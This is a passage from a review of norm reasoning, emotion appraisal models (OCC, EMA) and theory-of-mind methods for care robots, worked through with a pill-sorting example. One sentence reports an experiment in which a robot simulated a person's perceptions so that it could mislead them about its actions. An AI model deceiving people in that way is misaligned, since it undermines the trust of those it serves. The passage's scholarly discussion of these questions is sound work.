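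1. The goal manager, the component that turns goals into actions, divides the task into finding an object, picking it up and bringing it.
2. To find an object, the robot uses a rule that anything with a sharp edge can be used for cutting in a kitchen. The rule has a confidence of 0.8. The robot is 0.95 confident that the knife has a sharp edge and certain that it is in a kitchen, so its confidence that the knife will do is 0.8 × 0.95 × 1.0 = 0.76.
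3. To pick the knife up, it would normally hold the blade so that it can offer the handle. But this blade is dirty, and another rule makes it acceptable to hold the handle.
4. Before each action, the robot compares what it is about to do with scenes in its memory. It looks for a similar structure, even if the objects differ. Walking up behind someone with a knife is most like a scene in which an attacker surprises someone with a baseball bat (a score of 0.4465). Next comes surprising someone with flowers (0.4285), and then carrying a hot saucepan past people while warning them (0.2910).
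5. The closest scene is a moral violation, so the robot changes its plan and warns the person before approaching. The saucepan scene is now the closest, and the robot goes ahead. If it could find no acceptable change, the procedure would stop with an error.

This worked example from a position paper shows how fragile the comparison is. The bat scored only 0.018 higher than the flowers. A slightly different description of the kitchen might have reversed that order, and the robot would have walked up behind the cook without a word. In the pill box case, false praise might resemble the behaviour of a kind teacher or of a swindler, depending on what the robot had in memory.

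The kitchen appears in the rule about sharp edges as a condition, and norms can depend on context in the same way. Jackson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Approach to Context-Sensitive Moral Cognition in Robot Cognitive Architectures*, write a norm as C ⇒ op(x). This means that in context C, the operator op marks the states or actions in x as forbidden, permitted or obligatory. They turn each norm into a condition on every step k of a plan:

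- C ⇒ forbidden(x) becomes ∀k ¬(C⟨k⟩ ∧ x⟨k⟩). At no step is the robot in context C while x holds.
- C ⇒ obligated(x) becomes ∀k ¬(C⟨k⟩ ∧ ¬x⟨k⟩). At no step is it in context C while x fails to hold.

The researchers connected DIARC to a planner that enforces these conditions, and to a program that recognises places from laser scans. They then told the robot to report who was in a corridor, a lab, a study room and a washroom. Reporting is harmless, but the robot first had to take a picture, and a norm forbade pictures in washrooms. The planner found a three-step plan for every place except the washroom. For the washroom, it returned the smallest set of requirements that could not all be met, which identified the picture as the problem. Earlier versions of DIARC checked only the next action and could have missed this conflict. The test used recorded scans, and the robot did not carry out the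 plans.

These conditions are absolute. If both duties in the pill-sorting example were such norms, the planner would find no plan. It would report that the duties conflict, but not how the robot should resolve the conflict.

### Refusing and questioning instructions

Many of a robot's goals come from people, so it also needs to decide whether to accept them. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list five things for a DIARC robot to consider: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing it would violate a norm. The last two enter a single rule:

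obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

The robot α adopts the goal φ if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission not to. The second condition is needed because obligations here are provisional. A supervisor's order creates an obligation, but if the act is unsafe, the robot also gains permission not to do it, and so does not adopt the goal. In standard deontic logic the second condition would be redundant, since an obligation to do something excludes permission not to do it.

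In a demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot to walk off the edge of a surface. It replied, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person promised to catch it, the robot treated the promise as an exception to its safety rule and walked.

The robot did not check whether the promise was sincere. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes a later version in which a robot refused to walk backwards because it had no rear sensors. When the person assured it that the area was safe, it answered that it could not know this because it did not trust them. But the robot only looked up whether it had a record of trusting this speaker, and did not try to infer whether they were lying.

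The same work shows how a robot can justify a refusal. When asked for a mug, the robot refuses and explains that the mug belongs to Ravenna and that she has not given permission. Scheutz and colleagues regard the general problem of deciding which requests to carry out as "AI-hard", partly because a robot would have to foresee long-term effects and new conflicts between norms.

A robot can seem willing to do something immoral just by asking which of two immoral readings of an ambiguous instruction a person meant. Experiments in *Agency and Influence* (Jackson, 2022), some of which used videos of a person and a robot, found that such questions can lead people to apply moral norms less strongly. Jackson and Williams therefore changed DIARC to check every reading of an instruction for violations before it asks for clarification. Jackson also found that the politeness of a refusal should depend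 on how severe the violation is, so the robot must again judge severity.

### Language models as a source of norms

In Jackson and colleagues' system, human operators entered the norms beforehand. Nobody could enter every norm of daily life, so a language model seems like a natural replacement. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that AI models predict such norms better than individual people do. However, noticing that a norm applies is harder than predicting it when asked about it.

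Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, tested whether language models use norms to interpret requests. Someone who asks for "the mug" while serving drinks probably wants a clean one, but someone washing up probably wants a dirty one. The researchers asked 210 people about such scenes, kept 51 in which the object that fitted the norm got the most votes, and generated 9,000 variations. GPT-4.1, the best of the twelve models, chose the expected object only 57% of the time from a description of the scene. It scored 99.6% when it also received a formal description and a list of the norms.

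The low score is partly due to the scenes being ambiguous. Depending on the norm, only 31% to 65% of people's answers named the expected object and nothing else. The near-perfect score is less surprising than it looks, because the list contained the norms the researchers had used to build the scenes.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models follow norms when they plan actions. It gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 550 simulated scenes, each with an everyday goal that the model could reach in an acceptable or an unacceptable way, such as by using a crossing or cutting across the road. When the instructions did not mention the norm, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A reminder of the general kind of norm, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%.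 Compliance with the norm of keeping out of private rooms rose from 0.7% to 71.3%.

A further test suggests that Gemini 3 Pro's main difficulty was noticing what mattered in the scene. Retrieving five general norms from a large database raised its compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A written description of the relevant objects and their locations raised compliance to 67.1%, although it mentioned no norm. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the descriptions, because the people who wrote them had already chosen which facts were relevant.

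Wallach and colleagues argue that a robot needs something like emotion to direct its attention. A robot does seem to need some guidance, but it may not have to resemble emotion. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to look at each scene and point out the relevant facts and a likely norm, and its hints raised Gemini's compliance to 50.2% without any modelled emotion.

Stating the rule also increased failures in which a model gave up the goal to follow the norm, or broke the norm to reach the goal, from 6.8% of trials to 21.9%. Even with every relevant norm available, a language model may still need help with conflicts. It could pass the norms to a defeasible logic that ranks them. The logic would then depend on the model's description of the scene, much as the robot arm depended on its estimate of the cube's position.

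### What the reasoner needs from elsewhere

Even with the right norms, the pill-sorting robot would need to know how bad each outcome is for this woman. Deontic systems usually classify acts only as permitted, forbidden or obligatory. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes converting each norm into a function that measures how fully an act complies with it, but this doesn't measure harm. Saying "One tablet is in the wrong place" complies fully with a norm of honesty and could still end her training. Better rules can supply the medical part, such as how dangerous it is to take a certain drug at night. The emotional part depends on her goals and on how she would interpret the remark. To estimate it, the robot needs a theory of mind and a model of appraisal that it can apply to her, but not a modelled emotion of its own.

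The robot would also need to know what the woman intended. If she put the tablet in the evening compartment because her doctor had changed the time of the dose, there is no mistake to correct. Rules can cover familiar cases, for instance by having the robot ask about any unexpected change. In other cases, the robot needs theory of mind to infer her intention, with her emotional expressions as evidence. Modelled anger in the robot cannot replace this inference, because the anger would depend on it.

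The hardest input is which norm matters most at this moment. A fixed ranking such as r1 > r2 gives the same answer whether she is mildly bored or about to give up for good. Better rules could make the ranking depend on her distress. Other designs give each duty a numerical weight or let a modelled emotion choose between ethical theories. A modelled emotion such as compassion could also make the ranking depend on her distress, by growing stronger as she becomes more distressed and so giving encouragement more weight. This might be convenient when there are too many situations to write a rule for each. But both the rule and the emotion would depend on the robot's estimate of her distress, so neither would help if that estimate were wrong.

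## How appraisal turns a broken norm into an emotion

A robot can use a norm system to detect that it has lied to a learner. To get from there to something like guilt, it also needs a theory of which judgements produce which emotions, and how strongly. Computer scientists most often use the OCC theory, named after Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins, who published it in 1988 and hoped that AI systems would use it to reason about emotion. In the second edition of *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions*, Ortony, Clore and Collins (2022) still distinguish emotions by how a person interprets a situation, and reject bodily feelings, behaviour and facial expressions as a basis for doing so. This makes the theory suitable for robots, which have no bodily feelings.

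### Goals, standards and tastes

In OCC, people judge events against their goals, actions against their standards, and objects against their tastes. An event is desirable if it helps a goal. An action is praiseworthy if it upholds a standard and blameworthy if it violates one. *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions* (Adam, Herzig and Longin, 2009) lists the 22 types of emotion that OCC derives from these judgements.

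| What a person appraises | Against what | Resulting emotions |
|---|---|---|
| An event that affects oneself | Goals | Joy, distress |
| An event one expected or expects | Goals | Hope, fear, satisfaction, disappointment, relief, fears-confirmed |
| An event that affects someone else | Goals, one's own and the other person's | Happy-for, sorry-for, resentment, gloating |
| An action | Standards | Pride or shame (one's own action), admiration or reproach (another's) |
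| An action together with its outcome | Standards and goals | Gratification or remorse (one's own action), gratitude or anger (another's) |
| An object | Tastes | Love, hate |

One piece of news can cause several emotions. Adam and colleagues imagine someone who loses a job to a friend and then learns that the friend exaggerated his CV. This person may be disappointed, happy for the friend, and reproachful about the cheating, but only the reproach depends on a norm.

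OCC does not specify where standards come from, and Adam and colleagues deliberately leave that open too. A roboticist can take the standards from a norm system. For example, on Malle and colleagues' scale from 0 (prohibited) to 1 (prescribed), a designer could count anything below 0.5 as blameworthy and anything above it as praiseworthy. Doubling the distance from 0.5 would then give a score between 0 and 1. If lying to a learner about her medicine has a value of 0.1, its blameworthiness is 0.8. If encouraging a flagging learner has a value of 0.8, its praiseworthiness is 0.6.

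False praise would make the robot both ashamed of deceiving the woman and proud of encouraging her. OCC allows such mixed feelings if they concern different aspects of what happened. A later model called EEGS addresses the further problem of choosing which feeling to show.

OCC has a separate branch for standards, so a lie can be shameful even if it does no harm. Scherer's appraisal checks instead run in a fixed order, with norms last, according to *AppraisalCloudPCT* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2023). A robot built that way would work out how a lie affected its goals before considering whether lying was wrong.

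### The same lie from a robot and from a carer

OCC also has a rule for how strong an emotion is. Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer, in *A Formal Model of Emotions*, summarise it. Each emotion has a list of variables that affect it, and their weighted sum is the emotion's potential. Subtracting a threshold gives the intensity, which never falls below zero:

intensity = max(0, potential − threshold)

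OCC does not fix the weights or thresholds, so every number in this example is invented. The robot has told the woman that her pill box is right when it is wrong. The lie has a blameworthiness of 0.8 and, because it departs somewhat from what people expect of a care robot, an unexpectedness of 0.5. For shame, blameworthiness has a weight of 0.7, unexpectedness has a weight of 0.3, and the threshold is 0.3.

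- Shame: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.41

Then she goes home with the wrong box. This outcome conflicts with the robot's goal that she take the right tablets and has an undesirability of 0.9. The robot now has grounds for remorse, because remorse takes the outcome into account. Let the weights be 0.4 for blameworthiness, 0.4 for undesirability and 0.2 for unexpectedness.

- Remorse: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.48

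Suppose that a human carer tells her the same lie while the robot listens. The norm and the outcome are the same, but people expect more honesty from a trained carer, so unexpectedness rises to 0.7. Because the carer lied rather than the robot, the robot's emotions are reproach and anger.

- Reproach: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.47
- Anger: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.52

Whether someone feels shame or reproach can depend on how strongly they identify with the person who acted. OCC calls this strength of unit, and it explains how a parent can be proud of a child's exam result. The card-playing robot that felt shame at its partner's bad moves works in a similar way. A care robot that identified with its whole team might be ashamed of the carer's lie.

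The threshold matters as much as the weights. A minor fib with a blameworthiness of 0.2 has a potential of only 0.29, so it produces no shame, which seems sensible. But OCC also suggests that a good mood raises the thresholds for negative emotions. If a pleasant morning raised the robot's threshold to 0.75, the same lie about the pill box would no longer produce shame. An engineer who wants shame to enforce a norm should probably keep the threshold independent of mood.

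Emotions also fade. Steunebrink and colleagues propose a curve on which intensity stays high for a while, drops steeply around the half-life, and reaches zero at twice the half-life. With a half-life of ten minutes, the robot's remorse would fall from 0.48 to about 0.24 after ten minutes and to zero after twenty, even if the tablet was still in the wrong compartment. In their model, particular actions can change the half-life, so a designer could prolong the remorse until the robot had corrected its lie.

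An example from Steunebrink and colleagues shows what can happen when nobody connects the norms to appraisal. It concerns gratification, which in OCC means approving of one's own praiseworthy act and being pleased with the result. Their program treats an act as praiseworthy if it achieves a new part of one of the agent's goals. A lie that keeps the woman doing her training achieves this, so the robot would be gratified by it.

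### EMA: appraisal over time, and coping

OCC classifies emotions but does not model their effects. EMA, which Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch describe in *EMA: A Process Model of Appraisal Dynamics* (2009), does both. Borotschnig (2025), in *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence*, counts it among the most influential models of its kind. EMA is named after *Emotion and Adaptation*, a book by the psychologist Richard Lazarus, who distinguished primary appraisal (does this help or threaten my goals?) from secondary appraisal (can I do anything about it?).

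An EMA agent keeps a continually updated representation of past events, its present situation and the futures its plans might lead to. It appraises each event in it by how relevant, desirable, likely and expected the event is, and by who caused it. Two further variables cover Lazarus's second question. Controllability is whether the agent can change an outcome, and changeability is whether the outcome might change for some other reason.

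The robot's emotion changes as the situation changes. If the woman's hand moves towards the evening compartment with a morning tablet, the bad outcome is likely but still avoidable, and the robot's emotion is fear. Once the tablet drops, the outcome is certain and the fear becomes sadness. If the robot then works out that she was following bad advice, EMA would label the emotion guilt if the advice came from the robot and anger if it came from the carer.

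The agent then copes in one of two ways. Problem-focused coping changes the world, for example by correcting the mistake or asking the carer for help. Emotion-focused coping changes the beliefs and desires behind the emotion, for example by giving up a goal, persuading itself that things will turn out well, or shifting the blame. People do all of this, and EMA was meant to model people, but emotion-focused coping would be alarming in a robot with duties. The robot could get rid of its guilt about a lie by deciding that the woman's daughter should have checked the box. A designer could avoid this by allowing only problem-focused coping.

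EMA is also less suited than OCC to representing norms, although it gives a better account of what happens after an appraisal. In EMA, guilt and anger depend on who caused an undesirable outcome, and there is no separate test of whether an act met a standard. A lie that harmed nobody would therefore trigger neither emotion unless a designer had made honesty itself one of the robot's goals.

### Emotions as logical formulas

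Adam and colleagues translate 20 of OCC's 22 emotions into logic, leaving out love and hate. Their operators say what an agent believes (Bel), thinks probable (Prob), finds desirable (Des) and holds to be ideal (Idl). The simplest definition is for distress, where φ stands for some state of affairs:

Distress(φ) = Bel φ ∧ Des ¬φ

The agent believes φ and would like it to be false. Guilt is not one of OCC's types, but remorse comes close to guilt in Haidt's sense, which is a response to harm one has done. For an agent's own action α and its result φ, the full definition of remorse is:

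Remorse(α, φ) = Bel Done(α, Idl ¬Happens(α, φ) ∧ Prob After(α, ¬φ)) ∧ Bel φ ∧ Des ¬φ

Let α be the robot's praise and φ the woman's going home with a wrongly filled box. The formula then has five conditions:

1. Done(α, …): the robot believes that it has just praised her, and that conditions 2 and 3 held beforehand.
2. Idl ¬Happens(α, φ): by its standards, its praise ought not to have led to her going home with the wrong box.
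3. Prob After(α, ¬φ): it thought that she would probably not go home with the wrong box, perhaps because she would notice the mistake first.
4. Bel φ: it now believes that she has gone home with it.
5. Des ¬φ: it does not want this.

Without the fifth condition, the emotion is shame. If someone else performed the action, the first four conditions define reproach and all five define anger. Because the logic treats every action as intentional, anything the robot does unintentionally counts as an event, like a sneeze, and the robot has an excuse for it. If a fault in its speech program made the robot utter praise, that could cause distress, but not shame or remorse.

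Adam and colleagues included the third condition because people often break standards without being ashamed, and shame seems to need some element of surprise. But the condition rules out remorse in a robot that lied even though it fully expected the woman to go home with the wrong box. A robot that was worse at predicting this outcome could feel more remorse. One remedy is to base the condition on what people expect of someone in the robot's role, which is closer to OCC's original variable, instead of on what the robot predicted.

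Adam and colleagues model ideals with standard deontic logic, so a conflict between honesty and keeping the woman in training would again produce a contradiction, and the robot would be both proud and ashamed of whatever it did. To prevent this, the norm system would have to resolve the conflict first and pass on only the winning duty. A robot that told the truth could not then feel ashamed of driving her away, though it could still be distressed if it wanted her to stay.

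Another simplification is that the robot adopts every norm it believes exists, so it could not know that a community forbids something and privately disagree. It can still believe that the woman reproaches it without feeling ashamed itself, because her standards may differ from its own.

Adam and colleagues point out that their logic cannot say that φ would have been false if the agent had not acted. They simply assume the connection. Guiraud, Longin and colleagues, in *The face of emotions*, build a logic with an operator for responsibility, alongside belief, goals and ideals, and use it to analyse what people express when they apologise, thank or reproach someone. Such an operator allows a much shorter definition of guilt. If Resp φ means that φ is true and the agent could have prevented it, one could write:

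Guilt(φ) = Bel Resp φ ∧ Idl ¬φ

This version has no surprise condition, so foreseeing the harm would not exempt a robot from guilt. It also covers omissions, such as seeing the misplaced tablet and saying nothing. *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* extends this kind of analysis to collective guilt, which might apply when a robot and a carer each left it to the other to speak up.

These formulas are either true or false, so a robot could use them to decide whether an emotion such as guilt occurs. If it also needed to know how strong the emotion is, it could use OCC's intensity rule.

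### A robot that talks itself through an appraisal

In *Towards robot affective appraisal linking inner speech and emotion*, Pipitone, Corvaia and Chella (2026) put an appraisal model into Pepper, a humanoid robot that reasons by talking to itself out loud. In their main scenario, the robot and a person lay a table according to formal etiquette by moving items on a tablet. When something happens, the robot looks up related concepts in its knowledge base and says them. It then treats its own words as something new it has heard and looks up concepts related to those. The loop stops when the robot finds no new concepts or is two steps away from the original ones.

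The robot uses the information it has collected to compute four main variables: the likelihood of a bad outcome, controllability, changeability and desirability. If an action breaks a rule, the researchers set the likelihood of a bad outcome at 90% and desirability at −1. If it does not, they set the likelihood at 10%.

In one case, the person harshly asks the robot to put the bread plate where the water glass belongs. Good working conditions bring the likelihood down from 90% to 70%. Taking account of the noise and the harsh voice, the robot arrives at a controllability of −0.46 and a changeability of 1.05. It also subtracts 0.31 for the distance from the right place and adds 1 because there is still a chance to correct the mistake:

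−0.46 − 1.05 − 1 − 0.31 + 1 = −1.82

The program rescales this to a valence (pleasantness) of −0.56 and combines it with an arousal score of 0.4. It then picks the closest of five emotions on a map of valence and arousal, in this case annoyance.

When the person later moves the plate to the right place, the robot is happy. But the total for that case, 11.26, includes a bonus of 13 for correct placement, which the researchers chose by trial and error. The other terms add up to −1.74, nearly as negative as when the plate was in the wrong place. The arousal score is also odd, because it depends only on the robot's battery and temperature. If a weaker battery had lowered it from 0.4 to 0, the emotion closest to the robot's response to the same breach of etiquette would have been sadness.

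Pipitone and colleagues tested the model in two ways. They first ran it on simplified versions of stressful episodes from a clinical questionnaire and compared its output with the average answers of healthy adults. Some episodes involved a bad situation that might be put right, and others involved an impending loss. The researchers measured how controllability, changeability and valence shifted from the start of an episode to its middle. The model's average error was 0.83, compared with 1.13 for EMA.

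The comparison is weaker than it looks because they designed their formulas to reproduce the questionnaire's trends. The valence scores are hard to compare, since a good ending scores 3.57 in their model and 0 in EMA, so the scales seem to run in opposite directions. But without valence, their model's advantage over EMA grows, with an error of 0.64 against EMA's 1.22.

In the second test, 54 students watched seven scenes, five of them live with Pepper and two on video with a smaller robot called Nao. About 80% of those who completed the questionnaires picked the intended emotion from a list of five. Of these, 68% said it fit the scene, 10% said it did not, and most of the rest left the question blank. Before they saw the list, half had named an emotion when describing the scene in their own words.

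The students could clearly follow what the robot was supposed to be feeling, but it is less clear that its reasoning helped them. The robot announces its emotion, adding "very" or "a bit" to show its strength, so some students may just have repeated what they heard. The study had no silent robot for comparison, and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

The model does not represent blame, the most important variable for moral emotions, so it cannot distinguish a rule that the robot broke from one that its partner broke. Its five emotions also do not include shame or guilt. Designers can add variables, but each one only raises or lowers valence, so a blame variable would lower the robot's valence without determining whether it was ashamed of itself or angry with someone else.

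### Do particular wrongs produce particular emotions?

Cameron, Lindquist and Gray (2015) reviewed the research in *A Constructionist Review of Morality and Emotions* and found little support for the common assumption that each kind of wrong has its own emotion, though many psychologists have paired harm with anger and impurity with disgust. They favour constructionism, the theory that people put emotions together from general ingredients. These include core affect, a state that is more or less pleasant and more or less activated, and the concepts a person uses to make sense of that state. If impurity and disgust seem to go together, it may be because both are unpleasant in similar ways and share some of the same concepts.

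This is a problem for any robot that uses Haidt's list as a lookup table, for example by taking a disgusted face as a sign that somebody has broken a rule about the body. It hardly affects OCC's definitions. In OCC, theft, lying and desecrating a shrine are all blameworthy, and whether the emotion is shame, reproach or anger depends on who acted and how things turned out.

The broader theory is harder to accommodate because, if people differ in the concepts they use to interpret an unpleasant state, no single formula for remorse will hold for everyone. The woman with the pill box might meet every condition in Adam and colleagues' definition of shame yet describe herself as tired. A robot using the definition to predict her feelings should treat the result as a guess and check it against what she says.

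Accuracy about people matters less for the robot's own modelled emotions, because a guilt variable only has to work in the program. But the objection does raise the question of what the label "guilt" adds. The remorse of 0.48 in the pill-sorting example came from blameworthiness, undesirability and unexpectedness, and the robot could use those three numbers directly to make decisions. Combining them into one number loses information, since a serious lie with a mild outcome can get the same score as a mild lie with a serious outcome. The label would be more useful when the robot had to apologise, because "I feel bad about what I told you" means more to most people than three numbers.

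## How a robot infers what people believe, intend and feel

Before a robot apologises to the woman with the pill box or corrects her, it has to work out what she already knows and how she feels. Psychologists often test this ability in children with a false-belief task. A character puts something away and leaves the room, somebody else moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look for it when they return. To answer correctly, the child must distinguish what the character believes from what is true. A robot that has falsely praised the woman has to do the same, because she now believes her box is right.

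Engineers have three main ways to make a robot infer what a person believes, intends and feels. The robot can run its own decision process as if it were in the person's position. It can assume that the person acts sensibly and work out which beliefs and wishes would explain what they did. Or it can describe the scene to a language model and ask what the person is thinking or feeling.

### Simulating other people

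According to *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026), roboticists generally regard Brian Scassellati's 2002 paper on a theory of mind for a humanoid robot as the first systematic attempt to bring models of child development into robotics. Scassellati started with abilities that infants have at about four months. His programs enabled Cog, a robot at MIT, to direct its visual attention, find faces, track eyes, and distinguish animate from inanimate things. These abilities are far short of attributing beliefs, but a robot needs them first, because it cannot tell whether a woman has seen a misplaced tablet without knowing where she is looking.

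Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, classes Scassellati's work with "theory theory", on which people understand each other through learned or innate rules about how minds work. The rival simulation theory holds that people imagine themselves in the other person's place and use their own minds to predict what she will do. Winfield's robots are based on simulation. Each contains a simulator of itself and its surroundings, which he calls a consequence engine:

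1. The robot records where it and everyone nearby are, and copies the scene into the simulator.
2. Its controller lists the actions it could take next.
3. The simulator tries out each action and predicts the consequences for the robot and for the others.
4. An evaluator compares the consequences by a standard such as safety, or a rule against letting a human come to harm.
5. Once it has tested every action, it advises the controller which to avoid or choose.

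In one set of trials, a small humanoid robot predicted that a second robot, which stood in for a person, was walking into danger. The first robot left its route and crossed the second's path. The second stopped, and the first continued to its goal. In a variant, the first robot called out "danger!" If the second replied that it understood, the first reclassified it from irresponsible to responsible and let it walk on.

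Winfield also tested the robot with two stand-ins heading for danger at once and no rule for choosing between them. In three of five trials, the robot set off towards one and then switched to the other, because it re-evaluated the situation about once a second. A pill-sorting robot that kept revising its estimate of the woman's mood could switch in a similar way, starting to correct her and then praising her instead.

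These robots are much better at predicting movements than thoughts or feelings. In the rescue trials, the robot simulated itself in detail but assumed that the others would keep walking straight unless something was in the way. Winfield acknowledges that his robots neither have nor model emotions. Such a robot could predict that the woman will knock over her glass, but not that a blunt remark will discourage her.

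A better simulation would also make deception easier. Winfield describes an experiment by Gray and Breazeal in which a robot simulated how a person would perceive its actions and used the results to choose actions that misled the person about what it was doing. A robot could use the same ability to tell the truth tactfully.

In *Transferring Adaptive Theory of Mind to social robots*, Bianco and Ognibene (2019) point out that simulation works well only if the two minds are similar. The observer also has to keep its own beliefs and wishes out of the simulation, which people often fail to do. For example, a robot that treats every correction as useful information would wrongly predict that the woman will welcome one.

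### Working backwards with Bayes' rule

A robot can infer a person's state of mind from its effects. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe theory of mind as an inverse problem. A forward model predicts what someone will do from her beliefs and desires, while an inverse model infers her beliefs and desires from what she did. Bayes' rule inverts the forward model by combining how likely each state of mind was beforehand with how well it explains the evidence.

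Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.3 that the woman is frustrated, and then sees her frown. People in her position frown with probability 0.8 if they are frustrated and 0.2 if they are not.

P(frustrated | frown) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The frown has doubled the probability that she is frustrated, but there is still more than a one in three chance that she is not. Whether the robot should act differently depends on what is at stake. In this invented example, the robot scores two truthful responses from 0 to 10 by how well each would turn out.

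| Response | Score if she is frustrated | Score if she is not | Expected score before the frown | Expected score after the frown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point out the mistake at once | 2 | 10 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Mention the tablets she got right, take a break, then correct the mistake | 8 | 6 | 6.6 | 7.3 |

The frown changes what the robot should do, from correcting her at once to taking the gentler course. The two responses are equally good at a probability of 0.4, so a weaker sign that raised the estimate only to 0.35 would not have changed the decision.

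The result is sensitive to the numbers. If this woman often frowns when she concentrates, the probability of a frown without frustration might be 0.6 instead of 0.2. The posterior probability of frustration would then be only 0.36, and the robot should correct her straight away. The robot could also ask how she is getting on. If it knew whether she was frustrated, it could always choose the better response, for an expected score of 8.7. Asking could therefore add up to 1.4 points, if she answers honestly and does not mind being asked.

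The likelihoods for a frown have to come from data about people's expressions, but a robot can calculate those for a deliberate action from a model of planning. This method, called inverse planning, assumes that people usually choose actions that serve their goals, given their beliefs. Say the woman carefully moves a morning tablet to the evening compartment. That would be odd if she believed she should take it in the morning, but quite natural if she believed her doctor had changed the time. Ho and Griffiths report that adults, children and even infants reason about others in roughly this way, considering their goals and how much effort an action takes.

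Ho and Griffiths also say that the assumption of human rationality is false, because people take shortcuts and make predictable mistakes. A robot that expected the woman to be fully rational might mistake a slip of her hand for a choice, or her exhaustion for indifference to her medicine. Bianco and Ognibene add that a leading Bayesian model of this kind requires too much computation for live interaction. Some robots avoid this computation because their programmers have narrowed the problem. One robot could tell a partner about something the partner had missed, but only because its designers had listed in advance where a hidden object might be.

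*Mathematical Models of Theory of Mind* (Morão Patrício and Jamshidnejad, 2022) presents a model for robots that help people over months. It adds emotions, personality and biased thinking to the usual beliefs and goals. Beliefs trigger emotions, personality makes these stronger or weaker, and emotions can in turn change a person's goals. For example, someone might set out to finish a task, become frustrated, and then want only to stop. The researchers fitted the model to 15 people and report that it predicted their states of mind and behaviour precisely. That is a small group, and a robot would need to know someone quite well before it could fit a model to them.

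### Appraising an event from someone else's point of view

Once a robot has estimated what the woman believes and wants, it can use those estimates to appraise an event as she would. In *Modeling Appraisal in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Si, Marsella and Pynadath (2008) built this kind of appraisal into Thespian, a program for interactive stories. Each character has goals of different importance and one or more mental models of every other character, each a complete copy of what that character might believe and want. Red Riding Hood might think there is a 40% chance that the wolf wants to eat people and a 60% chance that it does not. When the wolf acts, Thespian uses Bayes' rule to update these percentages.

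To predict how another character will feel, Thespian computes appraisal variables from that character's supposed beliefs and goals. The extent to which an event helps or hinders them is the change in how well things are going for them, divided by how well they were going before:

congruence = (value after − value before) / |value before|

If the woman's situation is worth 10 to her and the misplaced tablet reduces it to 5, congruence is −0.5. If it had been worth 50, the same loss would give only −0.1. This fits the idea that a small setback is worse for someone who is already struggling. But dividing by the starting value produces strange results when that value is near zero. In a simulation of small talk, a greeting had a relevance of about 30 billion, presumably because the other person's situation had been worth almost nothing beforehand.

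Control depends on whose beliefs the program uses. In another example, the wolf has swallowed Granny, and only the hunter can save her. Granny believes there is a 50% chance that he is nearby and a 60% chance that his shot would kill the wolf, so her control is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If she believed that he never missed, it would be 0.5. By the pill-sorting robot's estimate, anyone can move a tablet back in a second. But if the woman believes she will never learn to do this, her own sense of control is close to zero, and the robot must use that value to predict her discouragement.

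By default, Thespian uses only the most probable mental model of each character. Given a 63% chance that the woman is frustrated, it would treat her as frustrated and ignore the 37% chance that she isn't. The robot in the worked example weighed both possibilities, which is safer when ignoring the less likely one could cause harm.

Si and colleagues mostly illustrated their model with stories. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, tested theirs against the judgements of about 2,000 people. They used a British game show in which two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The model predicts a player's emotions in three steps:

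1. It infers from the player's choice what she wanted and expected. She may care about money, about not ending up with less than the other player, about not taking more than her share, and about what the audience will think of her on each of these counts. If she split, she probably expected the other player to split as well.
2. It appraises the outcome from her point of view. It computes how far she got what she wanted, how this compares with what she expected, and what would have happened if either player had chosen differently.
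3. It converts these appraisals into strengths for 20 emotions, including guilt, envy, gratitude and relief.

To learn the conversion in the last step, the researchers asked 554 people to predict how players would feel. They then tested the model on predictions by 1,512 other people, who also saw a photograph and a brief description of each player, such as "Software engineer at Google". The model scored 0.854 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with those predictions.

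Two ablations suggest which parts of the model mattered. Its score fell to 0.762 when it could not learn anything about players' wishes and expectations from their choices. With money as the only motive, the score fell to 0.663, and the model largely failed to predict social emotions such as guilt, envy and gratitude. Money did not fully explain joy either, since people expected a player who split the pot to be about as happy as one who stole it all and got twice as much.

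The model was less good at predicting how players' emotions would differ in the same situation. It scored 0.439, but both reduced versions did far worse, at 0.089 and 0.116. The result also shows a danger, because a photograph and a job are mainly cues to stereotypes. A robot that used this method might infer that the woman with the pill box was likely to be confused or discouraged just because she is old.

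Houlihan and colleagues modelled what observers expect players to feel, but did not test whether players felt it. A robot could match the observers' judgments perfectly and still misjudge what the woman feels. The model also covers only emotions about outcomes that have already happened, which leaves out hope and fear. It could not represent the daughter's fear that her mother will take the wrong dose. The game show has fixed rules and only four outcomes, whereas a robot in a kitchen would first have to work out what was going on.

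### Accident, intention and coercion

A robot that can infer someone's goals can begin to tell accidental harm from malice. Suppose it sees the woman's daughter move a pill to the wrong compartment. The robot starts with a 2% chance that the daughter wants to make her mother look incapable. If she does, she would misplace a pill on half of her visits, and if she means no harm, she would do so by accident on 2% of them.

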